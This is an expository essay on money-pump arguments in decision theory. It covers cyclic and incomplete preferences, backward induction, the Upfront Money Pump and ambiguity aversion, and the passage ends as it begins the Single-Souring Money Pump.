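# Backward induction, precaution and money pumps against incomplete preferences

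## Preferences, decision trees and the standard money pump

Decision theory is the study of how a person's choices ought to fit with their beliefs and desires. Much of it concerns which patterns of preference a rational person can have. One way to test a pattern is to imagine a series of offers to trade and work out whether someone with those preferences would end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers call a series with this result a money pump.

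The natural defence is to look ahead. Someone who knows which offers are coming can predict their later choices and refuse the early trade that starts the trouble. But Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that foresight itself can lead people to pay for what they already have if they have options they cannot rank. If he is right, rationality requires a person to rank all options, even one career against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers doubt this. On their view, rationality constrains the judgments people hold but does not require them to have a judgment about every pair of options.

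### Preferential gaps

A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect is one with a single possible outcome. Most of the examples below use sure prospects, so the probabilities matter little.

The basic relation between prospects is "at least as preferred as", written ≿. Three further relations follow from it, depending on which way it holds:

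| Relation | Is X ≿ Y? | Is Y ≿ X? |
|---|---|---|
| X ≻ Y (X is strictly preferred to Y) | yes | no |
| X ∼ Y (indifference) | yes | yes |
| X ∥ Y (preferential gap) | no | no |

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It rules out the last row of the table, and it is one of the four axioms from which Gustafsson derives expected utility theory, the orthodox view that a rational agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher probability-weighted average of some numerical utility.

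*Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Kay, who can spend six days at the beach with her children or take a two-month course in oil painting. Neither option is better for her. Seven days at the beach would be better than six, but still not better than the course. If the six-day holiday and the course were exactly equal for her, the extra day would make the holiday better than the course. The example is about what is better for Kay, but the same structure applies to her preferences.

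In Gustafsson's terms, the seven-day holiday is a sweetening of the six-day one, meaning the same prospect made certainly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring is the same prospect made certainly worse in one such respect, such as having a dollar less in the bank. He writes a souring of X as X⁻, and X⁺ is the matching label for a sweetening. In practice, gaps differ from indifference mainly because they persist under small sourings and sweetenings. Otherwise, as he points out, one could replace every indifference in an orthodox set of preferences with a gap and make the agent no easier to exploit.

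Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank prospects in a certain way if one were to compare them. So Kay has a gap between two prospects only if she would rank neither at least as high as the other on comparing them, not merely because she has never compared them. Some economists instead define preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice. Completeness then holds automatically, since Kay has to book something or book nothing, which is also a choice. The dispute about gaps arises only if preferences are attitudes that explain choices, as most philosophers and decision theorists think they are.

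### A model with two scores

A small model makes gaps easy to calculate with. Suppose Kay is torn between judging her options as a parent and as a painter, and each way of judging gives every option a score. She weakly prefers X to Y if X scores at least as high on both. She strictly prefers X if it also scores higher on at least one.

Let A be the holiday, with scores (10, 2), and B the course, with scores (2, 10). The holiday scores higher on the first measure and the course on the second, so A ∥ B. Money matters to Kay both as a parent and as a painter, so let each dollar she pays subtract 1 from both scores (the rate is arbitrary). The holiday with a dollar less is A⁻ = (9, 1), and the course with a dollar less is B⁻ = (1, 9).

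A⁻ is lower than A on both scores, so Kay prefers A to A⁻. Against B, however, A⁻ still wins on the first score, 9 to 2, and still loses on the second, 1 to 10. The gap remains:

A ≻ A⁻, while A⁻ ∥ B and A ∥ B.

A gap of this kind survives only a limited loss. Taking seven dollars away from the holiday lowers its scores to (3, −5), which still beats the course on the first score, so the gap remains. Taking away an eighth dollar lowers them to (2, −6), and Kay then prefers the course. Someone who simply adds the two scores together would be indifferent between the original holiday and the course, since both total 12. Taking one dollar away from the holiday would lower its total to 10, and that person would then prefer the course.

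The model can also represent risky prospects if we take the expected value of each score separately. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (6, 6), and there is a gap between it and each of the two options.

The model simplifies a standard device. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers represent an agent who lacks determinate preferences by a set of utility functions. Many of them exclude an option when another available option does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Two functions are enough here. Gustafsson discusses an example by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with the same structure as Kay's case, in which the agent is undecided between two rankings. From best to worst, one is A, A⁻, B and the other is B, A, A⁻.

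### How to read a decision tree

A decision tree sets out a series of choices in order. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent chooses, and any circles mark chance events. In a tree of trade offers, the agent goes up at a node to accept the trade and down to refuse it. Each path ends in a prospect, which is what the agent finally holds.

A plan specifies what to choose at each node the agent could reach while following it. It omits nodes the agent can't reach that way, so "refuse the first offer" is a complete plan if refusing ends the series. A plan is available at a node if the agent can intentionally follow it from there.

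In the trees that matter for the argument, the agent knows the whole tree before making any choice. Without that condition, a loss would be little evidence against the agent's preferences, because a trader who knows what is coming can take money from a sensible customer who does not. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first node to the last. People may change their minds, but escaping a money pump by giving up the preferences under examination does little to defend those preferences.

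### Three cups of coffee

The best-known money pump targets a different defect from Kay's. It works against cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. (In what follows A, B and C are three new options, and have nothing to do with the holiday and the course.)

Each of these preferences can look reasonable on its own. Gustafsson, adapting older examples, imagines a coffee drinker who has a sweet tooth but is trying to eat less sugar. Cup A has one lump, B has two, and C has three. The drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and so prefers the cup with less sugar in each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between A and C, and prefers C because it is sweeter. The drinker's preferences are therefore A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

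The drinker starts with A. An exploiter, who wants to take money from the drinker without giving up anything, has three offers ready:

| Node | Drinker holds | Exploiter offers | If accepted | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | on to node 2 | ends with A |
| 2 | C | B | on to node 3 | ends with C |
| 3 | B | A⁻ | ends with A⁻ | ends with B |

This tree has four plans, one for each possible ending. Suppose the drinker considers each offer as if it were their only choice. At node 1 they prefer three lumps to one, and accept. At node 2 they prefer two lumps to three, and accept. At node 3 the exploiter offers the original one-lump cup back for a small payment, and since the drinker prefers one lump to two, they pay. They end up with A⁻, the cup they started with and a little less money, when they could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

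The last step assumes that the drinker prefers A⁻ to B, and someone might try to avoid the pump by preferring never to pay for anything. Gustafsson blocks this with a principle about margins: if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, then the agent still prefers some souring of X, perhaps a tiny one, to Y. The argument works with anything the agent would rather have more of than less, not just money.

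The example goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A department head offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. He pays $25 to swap the assistant professorship for the associate one, then another $25 to swap that for the full professorship. The department head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, the post he started with. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring the example. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in a paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

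Davidson and colleagues may not have meant the story as a money-pump argument in the modern sense. They argue more simply that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and that Mr. S. has no such choice because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson suggests that the part of the story with the department head may only have illustrated this point.

The same paper contains an early and rather relaxed treatment of Completeness. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They reply that their axiom covers only the alternatives in a given set, so it can be read as restricting the set to comparable things. This is a fair way to limit a formal theory, but it does little to protect someone like Kay, because an exploiter can still put the holiday and the course in the same tree.

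The department head's trick would not work on Kay. Each move to an option she strictly prefers raises the sum of the two scores, so a chain of such moves can never bring her back to where she began, let alone to a soured version of it. Her preferences are incomplete but not cyclic, and a money pump against her would have to exploit their incompleteness.

### Four ways of choosing over time

The coffee drinker takes each offer in isolation, which is called myopic choice. A naive agent instead considers all the available plans, picks one with a prospect worth choosing, and starts on it without asking whether they will later depart from it. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means working out how they would choose later in the tree and letting that forecast guide what they do now. A resolute agent adopts the plan that seems best at the outset and sticks to it, even if they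 would prefer to depart from it at later nodes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the Sirens. He would most like to do so untied, hear them sing and continue home. A naive Ulysses therefore sails untied, but the song changes what he wants and he stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. The case is less useful for explaining resolute choice, because defenders of resolute choice are mostly concerned with agents whose basic attitudes do not change along the way. They disagree about what makes such an agent stick to the plan.

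Being naive does not protect the coffee drinker from the pump. It is hard even to say which plan a naive agent with cyclic preferences should pick, because for each of A, A⁻, B and C, the drinker prefers another available prospect. Gustafsson borrows a rule from the literature on cycles, which excludes a prospect X only if some available Y is preferred both to X and to everything that X is preferred to. On natural assumptions, this rule excludes A⁻, because A meets the condition for Y, and leaves A, B and C. So the drinker may set out to get B by accepting two trades and refusing the third. But at node 3 only B and A⁻ are left, and the drinker prefers A⁻, so the drinker abandons the plan and accepts the third trade.

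A resolute drinker who plans to keep A keeps it. Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that no one can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggests that the rationality of action should be assessed choice by choice rather than over the whole series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic worry, that an agent who chooses against their own preference to follow an old plan seems to defy the very notion of preference. If keeping to plans matters to the agent, their preferences should arguably reflect that already.

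### From a pump to an argument

A story about someone losing money does not by itself show that their preferences are irrational, so Gustafsson adds two principles to reach that conclusion.

Under the Principle of Unexploitability, a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free. More precisely, suppose that an agent prefers X to its souring X⁻, knows what decision problem they face, and has two plans available. One leads to X and is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. The other leads to X⁻. If the agent is rational, they do not follow the plan that leads to X⁻.

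Gustafsson defends the condition about walking away because the simpler principle, that it is always irrational to end up with X⁻ when X was available, is too strong. In some infinite series of trades, even agents with impeccable preferences would violate it. He also finds it especially worrying when an agent lets an exploiter gain without giving anything up. If the exploiter has to give up one good to get the payment, the agent may well end up with something they prefer to what they had, and then they have not paid for what they could have kept.

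The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability extends the verdict from actions to preferences. If a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every possible situation. The idea is that there is no rational luck, so whether Mr. S. is rational should not depend on whether he happens to work for a cynical department head.

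The tree only has to be possible, so it doesn't matter that hardly anyone ever meets an exploiter with a prepared list of trades. The argument does not predict that cyclic agents will go broke, and it would hold even if their preferences benefited them on the whole. This makes the principle strong, since a single contrived case is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational in every situation. One can agree that paying for nothing is foolish without accepting that principle. Rabinowicz questions whether exploitability has to be a proof of irrationality. He compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that ties a person's present degrees of belief to those they expect to have later.

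A money pump "forces" an agent with certain preferences to pay only if the agent has no rational way to avoid paying, whatever they can foresee. It is not enough that they might pay, or that they would pay if they chose myopically. The standard money pump fails this test because a sophisticated coffee drinker can see at node 2 where the third offer leads, and stops there.

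## Backward induction when every later choice has one answer

Backward induction starts from the end of a decision tree. The agent takes a node with no further choices after it and works out which option they would pick there. They then treat reaching that node as equivalent to getting that option. This shortens the tree, and the agent repeats the step until only the first choice remains.

The method gives one answer at every node as long as the agent strictly prefers one of the two resulting outcomes to the other. Cyclic preferences meet this condition, since the coffee drinker has a strict preference between any two cups. The drinker also never has to choose among all the cups at once, which is what caused trouble for the naive agent.

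### Solving the standard pump

In the standard pump, the drinker, whose preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, starts with A and gets offers of C, B and A⁻ in turn, until the first refusal. At node 3 they would hold B and pay to get A back, ending up with A⁻. The choice at node 2 is therefore between A⁻ and C. Gustafsson assumes that the drinker prefers C to A⁻, which is plausible because they prefer C even to A. So they would refuse at node 2 and keep C. This means that accepting the first trade at node 1 leads to C, which the drinker prefers to A. They accept the first trade, refuse the second, and end up with C, having paid nothing.

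*Money Pump with Foresight* also works through a variation in which the drinker prefers A⁻ to C and still escapes. This drinker would accept the second and third offers, would therefore see at node 1 that the first trade leads to A⁻, and would keep A. The same holds for any pump in which a refusal ends the offers. Sophisticated agents correctly predict where accepting the first offer would lead, and they can keep what they have by refusing it, so they accept only if they prefer the predicted outcome to what they have.

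The reasoning at node 3 leaves out how the drinker got there. They once had A for free, so paying for it now only gets back what they had. If that history gave them a reason to refuse at node 3, the prediction that settles node 2 would fail. Whenever backward induction replaces a later node with a single outcome, it therefore relies on the principle that the rational status of the options at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability, takes it for granted in these arguments, and defends it separately against people who think that agents should stick to earlier plans.

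### A pump that works against foresight

The philosopher Frederic Schick gave the informal version of this defence in 1986, when he wrote that someone with cyclic preferences "need not act as if he wore blinders". Edward McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, agreed in 1990 that backward induction stops the pump, as did Wlodek Rabinowicz in 1995. In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that backward induction does not stop and published it in *Money Pump with Foresight*.

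His persistent exploiter always makes three offers. If the drinker refuses one, the exploiter makes it again at the next stage. The table shows a simplified version in which only the last trade costs money. The final column gives what the drinker would end up with from each node if they used backward induction.

| Node | How the drinker gets there | Holds | Offer | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
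| 1 | start | A | C | A⁻ |
| 2 | accepts at 1 | C | B | A⁻ |
| 3 | accepts at 1 and 2 | B | A⁻ | A⁻ |
| 4 | accepts at 1, refuses at 2 | C | B | B |
| 5 | refuses at 1 | A | C | B |
| 6 | refuses at 1, accepts at 5 | C | B | B |
| 7 | refuses at 1 and 5 | A | C | C |

No offers follow nodes 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the drinker would accept at each, because the exploiter is offering something they prefer to what they hold. That makes node 2 a choice between A⁻ and B, so they would accept there too. Node 5 is a choice between B and C, and they would accept again. Node 1 is then a choice between A⁻ and B, so the drinker accepts, makes all three trades and pays for the cup they started with.

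Refusing an offer at any node does not help the drinker. If they are going to accept every later offer anyway, refusing now only means making one fewer trade in total, and they always prefer the outcome of one more trade. Rabinowicz uses this reasoning to prove that the pump works with any number of offers, provided that the small payments never reverse the drinker's preferences.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

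The repeated-offers pump depends on a strong form of backward induction. *Grappling With the Centipede* (Rabinowicz 1998) sets out the standard objection to this form of reasoning. Agents who use it must expect to act rationally at every node in the tree, and they must expect to keep that confidence whatever happens, even at nodes they could reach only by acting irrationally. Both expectations seem unreasonable. If backward induction requires the drinker to accept at node 1, then a drinker who reaches node 5 has just made an irrational choice, and it is unclear why they should be sure of choosing well from then on.

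The worry also goes beyond confidence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that irrational choices might become a bad habit, in which case the drinker really would choose badly later.

Gustafsson shows that a single predicted mistake can stop the repeated-offers pump. Suppose the drinker expects that at node 4 they would irrationally refuse B and keep C. Node 2 is then a choice between A⁻ and C, so they would refuse there and end up with C. At node 1, accepting therefore leads to C, while refusing leads to B. They prefer B, so they refuse and get B without paying.

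On this objection, a rational drinker can make this prediction. Given the prediction, accepting at node 1 is irrational, and the drinker can reach node 4 only by accepting at node 1. So the drinker expects to make a mistake only after having already made one. Anyone who replies that a rational person does not expect to choose irrationally would have to insist that rational people keep full trust in themselves even after irrational choices, which the objection denies.

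*Money Pump with Foresight* gives the partial answer that agents can explain away a past deviation as an isolated mistake if the series is short and they start out firmly convinced that they use backward induction. Dougherty argues in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this does not help agents whose initial confidence is weak. He adds that the problem can arise before an agent has made any mistake. Before the first trade, the drinker has to predict what they would do at node 7, which they would reach only by wrongly refusing twice. Two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence, so the drinker may reasonably suspect that someone who had made both would make a third.

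Dougherty also says Rabinowicz is wrong to claim that the agent could reach every node except the last without violating backward induction. But the passage Dougherty quotes is about the standard pump, where the claim is correct. Dougherty's other points against the repeated-offers pump don't depend on this objection.

### Pumps that do without predictions

Dougherty's own pump does not require the agent to predict anything. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. The seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, so accepting is better whatever she does about the other two offers. If she accepts all three, she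 again has one pint of each flavour, but less money.

Dougherty's argument requires that Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that the pump does not work against Smith, who has cyclic preferences about a single pint but not once she owns two or more. Smith's preferences seem just as irrational as Jones's. The argument also assumes that accepting one trade has no causal effect on whether Jones accepts the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that Dougherty can secure this assumption, because a choice now may make the agent less rational later.

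A pump by John Cantwell also avoids the strong form of backward induction. The agent first picks one of three branches, which lead to a choice between A⁻ and B, between B⁻ and C, or between C⁻ and A. An agent whose cyclic preferences survive small payments would take the soured option on every branch, so they pay for something they could have had for free on another branch. But it need not be the thing they started with. Someone who starts with A and leaves with C⁻ has something they prefer to A, and the exploiter had to give up C to get the payment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz conclude that there is no clear sense in which anyone has exploited this agent.

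### The Upfront Money Pump

Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) had meanwhile presented a tree that avoids the worry about mistakes. The agent starts with A and can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A⁺, which is A with some extra money. Refusing a trade ends the series. The agent prefers C to A⁺ despite the extra money, so they would keep C at the last node. They prefer B to C, so they would keep B at the node before, and they prefer A to B, so they keep A at the start. Accepting every trade would have given them A⁺.

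This is self-defeating, but nobody has taken any money from the agent, who has only missed out on some. Rabinowicz continued to think that actual exploitation required a tree like his earlier one. The 2020 paper with Gustafsson showed otherwise. In their Upfront Money Pump, it is accepting a trade that ends the series:

| Node | Drinker holds | Exploiter offers | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
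| 1 | A | A⁻ | ends with A⁻ | on to node 2 |
| 2 | A | B | ends with B | on to node 3 |
| 3 | A | C | ends with C | ends with A |

The drinker accepts the first offer, even though the exploiter is simply asking for money, because of what would happen if they refused. At node 3 they would take C, because they prefer C to A. Node 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So node 1 is a choice between A⁻ and B, and they pay because they prefer A⁻. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

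Later forced payments in this area follow the same pattern, with the agent paying at the first node because of what they expect to do at the next one. The exploiter doesn't have to deliver anything, and the drinker makes only one choice. The pump also extends to longer cycles. If someone prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, but prefers Xₙ to X₁, the exploiter asks for a payment to stop at X₁, and then offers X₂, X₃ and the rest in order.

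Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version. Suppose the drinker would always pay one cent more for the cup they prefer, however much the cups already cost. The last offer is C for one cent. Going backward from there, the offers are B for two cents, A for three cents, and so on to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The drinker prefers each offer to the one after it, so they accept the first. The assumption about cents seems strong for preferences about coffee, but the argument doesn't need a large loss. As Schick pointed out in reply to an earlier complaint about trivial sums, any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

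### The proof from a weaker assumption

At every node of the Upfront Money Pump, a drinker using backward induction makes a choice that ends the series. Rabinowicz calls such decision problems BI-terminating. The repeated-offers pump isn't BI-terminating, because more offers follow whatever the drinker does at node 1.

For BI-terminating problems, a weaker assumption about rationality is enough. At any node that the drinker can reach without choosing irrationally, they choose rationally and trust themselves to choose rationally at every other such node. The assumption leaves open what they would do, or expect to do, after an irrational choice.

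The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the drinker can reach all three nodes of the Upfront Money Pump without making an irrational choice. Then they would take C at node 3, and they would expect this at node 2. Since they prefer B to C, refusing B would be irrational. But they must refuse B to reach node 3, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the first two refusals is irrational.

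Now suppose the drinker can at least reach node 2 without making an irrational choice. Then refusing at node 1 is not irrational, so the irrational refusal must be the one at node 2. The drinker would therefore accept B there, and at node 1 they would expect to do so. But they prefer A⁻ to B, so refusing at node 1 would be irrational, which is another contradiction. Refusing at node 1 is therefore irrational, and the drinker has to pay.

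One could object that paying is irrational too, which would leave the drinker with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that nothing prevents us from supposing that paying is rational. It clearly is if the drinker expects to take B after refusing, as the drinker may well do.

The drinker can no longer escape the pump by predicting a mistake. Suppose they expect that at node 3 they would irrationally keep A. Then they would do best to refuse at nodes 1 and 2 as well, since they would end up with A. But this makes refusing rational at both nodes, so they could reach node 3 without any irrational choice, and the weaker assumption then rules out the mistake they predicted. In the repeated-offers pump, by contrast, predicting a mistake at node 4 made it irrational to move towards that node. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz confirm that no parallel proof is available for that pump. If one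 assumes that refusing the first offer is rational, one can show that it leads to B, but not that accepting would have led to A⁻, since accepting might be irrational and anything might follow.

They adapted the proof from *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, which Rabinowicz wrote with John Broome in 1999. In the centipede game, two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. In the version in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if she stops at once. If Bob stops at the next turn, Ann gets 1 and he gets 4, and if Ann stops at the turn after that, she gets 4 and he gets 3. The payoffs continue to grow in this way, and each player does better by stopping just before the other would.

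Aumann proves that Ann stops immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that both players choose rationally at every point they actually reach. He considers the last point that play could reach. If that were not the first point, the player who moved just before it would have known that the game was about to end and would have gained by stopping sooner. He need not assume anything about how rationally players would behave at points they never reach.

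McClennen objects more strongly in *Exploitable Preference Changes* (2009), calling the appeal to backward induction in money pumps "simply unconvincing". He is discussing pumps against people who violate two other axioms of choice, not pumps against people with cyclic preferences. Still, because of the proof, such a critic can't answer the Upfront Money Pump by raising doubts about how people reason after mistakes. The critic must either deny that a drinker who has done nothing wrong so far would choose rationally, or would expect to, or reject Decision-Tree Separability and hold that the drinker's earlier choices change what it is rational to do at nodes 2 and 3.

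### Paying not to know

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use the weaker assumption against a different kind of agent. People are ambiguity-averse if they would rather bet when the odds are clear than when their evidence about the odds is poor. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. A typical ambiguity-averse agent prefers a $100 ticket on red from the first urn to a $100 ticket on red from the second, and the same goes for black. These preferences need not contain cycles or gaps.

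The first of the argument's two stages shows that the agent would lose one of its preferences on learning whether the two balls match in colour, whatever the answer. If they match, a ticket on red from the known urn wins exactly when a ticket on red from the unknown urn does, so the agent no longer prefers one to the other. If they don't match, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and red from the unknown urn wins exactly when black from the known urn does.

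If the agent would rank red from the unknown urn at least as high as red from the known urn on learning that the colours differ, then their original preference about red disappears whichever answer they get. If they would still prefer red from the known urn, they must also prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, because red from either urn now wins exactly when black from the other does. In that case, their original preference about black disappears whichever answer they get. Elga and Gustafsson assume that people compare tickets only by what they pay in the cases their evidence has not ruled out. This seems hard to deny, and many theories that permit ambiguity aversion are compatible with it.

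The second stage builds a pump. Let X be the ticket the agent prefers at the outset and Y the ticket they would rank at least as high as X after either answer. The agent starts with X⁻, a slightly worse version of X. At node 1 they can stop by accepting a further small penalty, which leaves them with X⁻⁻. If they refuse, they learn whether the balls match and then choose between keeping X⁻ and switching to Y.

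After either answer, they would rank Y at least as high as X and therefore above X⁻, so they would switch. But at node 1, before they have the answer, they prefer even X⁻⁻ to Y if the penalties are small enough. So they accept a penalty to avoid learning whether the balls match, although they could have kept X⁻ by refusing the first offer and not switching.

This tree is also BI-terminating, and the proof takes a single step. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse at node 1. Then they could reach either later node without an irrational choice, so they would switch to Y at either one, and would know this in advance. Since they prefer X⁻⁻ to Y, refusing at node 1 is irrational after all. An earlier result, from Teddy Seidenfeld in 1988, needed the strong form of backward induction and further conditions on the agent's preferences.

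The argument does not apply to people who consider ambiguity only to break ties, because they would not pay anything to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson also grant that a full case for calling ambiguity aversion irrational would have to answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability, and to show that people who are not ambiguity averse can avoid such money pumps.

### Could the drinker have kept A?

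To keep A in the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker has to refuse three times, and at node 1 they control only the first refusal. They know they would take B at node 2. So one can object that they could not ensure at node 1 that they would keep A, and that it's unfair to criticise them for failing to take an option they did not have. Gustafsson finds versions of this objection in work by Jordan Howard Sobel, Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak.

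He replies that the argument targets the drinker's preferences, not the choice at node 1, which seems rational given those preferences. The drinker cannot count on their later self to refuse only because their preferences are cyclic. We can check this by giving the same three offers to someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. That person would refuse C at node 3, so they would refuse B at node 2. At node 1 they can see that refusing leads to A, so they refuse and keep both the cup and the money.

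The reply makes the charge depend on the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which extends the verdict on actions to preferences. Given the cycle, backward induction requires the drinker to pay, and the Principle of Unexploitability forbids it. Gustafsson takes this conflict as evidence against the cycle. One could instead question whether the Principle of Unexploitability applies. It covers only plans that the agent can intentionally follow, and someone who is certain they would take B can hardly set out to refuse everything. But then the drinker's preferences prevent them from following a plan that the person without the cycle could follow, which itself seems like a defect.

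Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, is more forgiving and thinks that some cyclic preferences are reasonable. He imagines a man called George who has such preferences. Rabinowicz's repeated-offers pump ruins George because he is reasonable and well-informed enough to use backward induction. George would be safe if he were capable of resolute choice, but Sobel considers the lack of this capacity a misfortune rather than a fault.

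## When a preferential gap leaves a later choice open

The coffee drinker strictly prefers one option to the other at every node, so backward induction always carries back a single outcome. Suppose, however, that Kay knows she will later choose between the beach holiday with a dollar less, A⁻, and the painting course, B. She has a preferential gap between the two, so she cannot predict from her preferences which she would take. When she reasons backward from that node, she has to carry back both possibilities, the set {A⁻, B}.

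Indifference also leaves choices open, but the simple method still works there. As Huntley and Troffaes (2011) point out in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, the best options for someone who maximises expected utility all have the same expected utility, so it is enough to keep any one of them. Two options with a gap between them are not interchangeable. Kay prefers the original holiday, A, to A⁻ but not to B. Keeping A would therefore be clearly better than going to the later node if she replaced that node with A⁻, but not if she replaced it with B.

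### Telling a gap from indifference

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, define indifference as the lack of a strict preference either way. On that definition, Kay would be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A⁻, while preferring A to A⁻.

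Gustafsson separates the two by asking what happens when one option gets slightly worse. According to his principle of Weak Insensitivity to Souring, if X ∥ Y, then at least one of these holds:

- X has a souring X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ∥ Y.
- Y has a souring Y⁻ such that Y ≻ Y⁻ ∥ X.

The souring may have to be very small for the gap to remain. Suppose Kay could also book a holiday with a few sketching lessons, which scores 9.5 for her as a parent and 3 as a painter. The plain holiday scores 10 and 2, so there is a gap between them. Souring the plain holiday by a dollar lowers its scores to 9 and 1, and she then prefers the one with lessons. But souring it by ten cents lowers them only to 9.9 and 1.9, and the gap remains.

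There could be gaps that even the smallest souring closes. Gustafsson is willing to count such pairs as cases of indifference, because the main thing he later assumes about indifference is that any souring breaks it. So he treats the principle as a stipulation. He also mentions how John Broome draws the line for equal goodness, which is that two things are equally good if neither is better than the other, and whatever is better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. Gustafsson doesn't adopt a matching definition for preferences, because it would make the transitivity of rational preferences true by definition, and he wants to argue for it.

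Preferential gaps can also persist through small changes in probability. In an example that Gustafsson takes from Aumann, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. Between these cases, there may be a range of probabilities at which the person has a gap between the lottery and the cocoa, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips.

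*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives an example in which the gap comes from uncertainty about the probabilities. A walker is deciding whether to take a waterproof. With it, the walk is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the walk is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is exactly 50 percent, both options have an expected value of 12.5 and the walker is indifferent. Any increase in the value of a dry walk without the waterproof would then make leaving it at home strictly better.

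Now suppose the walker knows only that the chance of rain is between 45 and 55 percent, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in that range. Taking the waterproof is better by half a unit at 55 percent and worse by half a unit at 45 percent, so the walker prefers neither. This time a tiny increase makes no difference, because even a full extra unit for the dry walk would leave the waterproof slightly ahead at 55 percent.

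### Do gaps survive sourings on both sides?

Weak Insensitivity to Souring allows lopsided gaps, in which one option can be made slightly worse without closing the gap but the other can't. Gustafsson rules these out with a further principle, Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity: if X ∥ Y, and X has a souring X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ∥ Y, then Y has a souring Y⁻ such that Y ≻ Y⁻ ∥ X. He presents this as a requirement of rationality and a substantial assumption.

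His reason is that someone with a preferential gap between two options must be perplexed in some way about how they compare. If this perplexity is great enough for the gap to remain when one option is made slightly worse, the gap should plausibly also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead.

The two principles together imply Strong Insensitivity to Souring: if X ∥ Y, then X has a souring X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ∥ Y. By the weak principle, at least one of the two options has a suitable souring. If that option is Y, then X has one too by symmetry, so X has one either way. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that Y also has one.

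Kay's preferences automatically satisfy the strong principle, because each option is ahead of the other on one of her two scores, and a small enough loss doesn't change that.

Gustafsson considers the objection that some prospects have no sourings at all. Suppose a person cannot compare existing with never existing, and so has a preferential gap between a life and never having lived. The life could be a little worse, but it is hard to see how never existing could be worse for someone in any respect. Gustafsson replies by limiting both the symmetry principle and expected utility theory to prospects whose outcomes could result from some decision the agent might face. This excludes never existing, because nobody can face a choice that leads to their never having existed.

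This seems fair, and it doesn't affect Kay's case. The appeal to perplexity is less secure, since it is a claim about plausibility, not a proof. But the simplest money pump against gaps doesn't depend on that appeal. It only has to sour one of the two options, and an exploiter can start with whichever option the weak principle provides a souring for. Symmetry matters in more elaborate pumps, which sour both.

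### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Suppose Kay has booked the beach holiday. A travel agent offers to exchange it for the painting course, and tells her in advance that if she accepts, he will offer to exchange it back for a dollar. Gustafsson, who cites Ruth Chang's 1997 work for the case, calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

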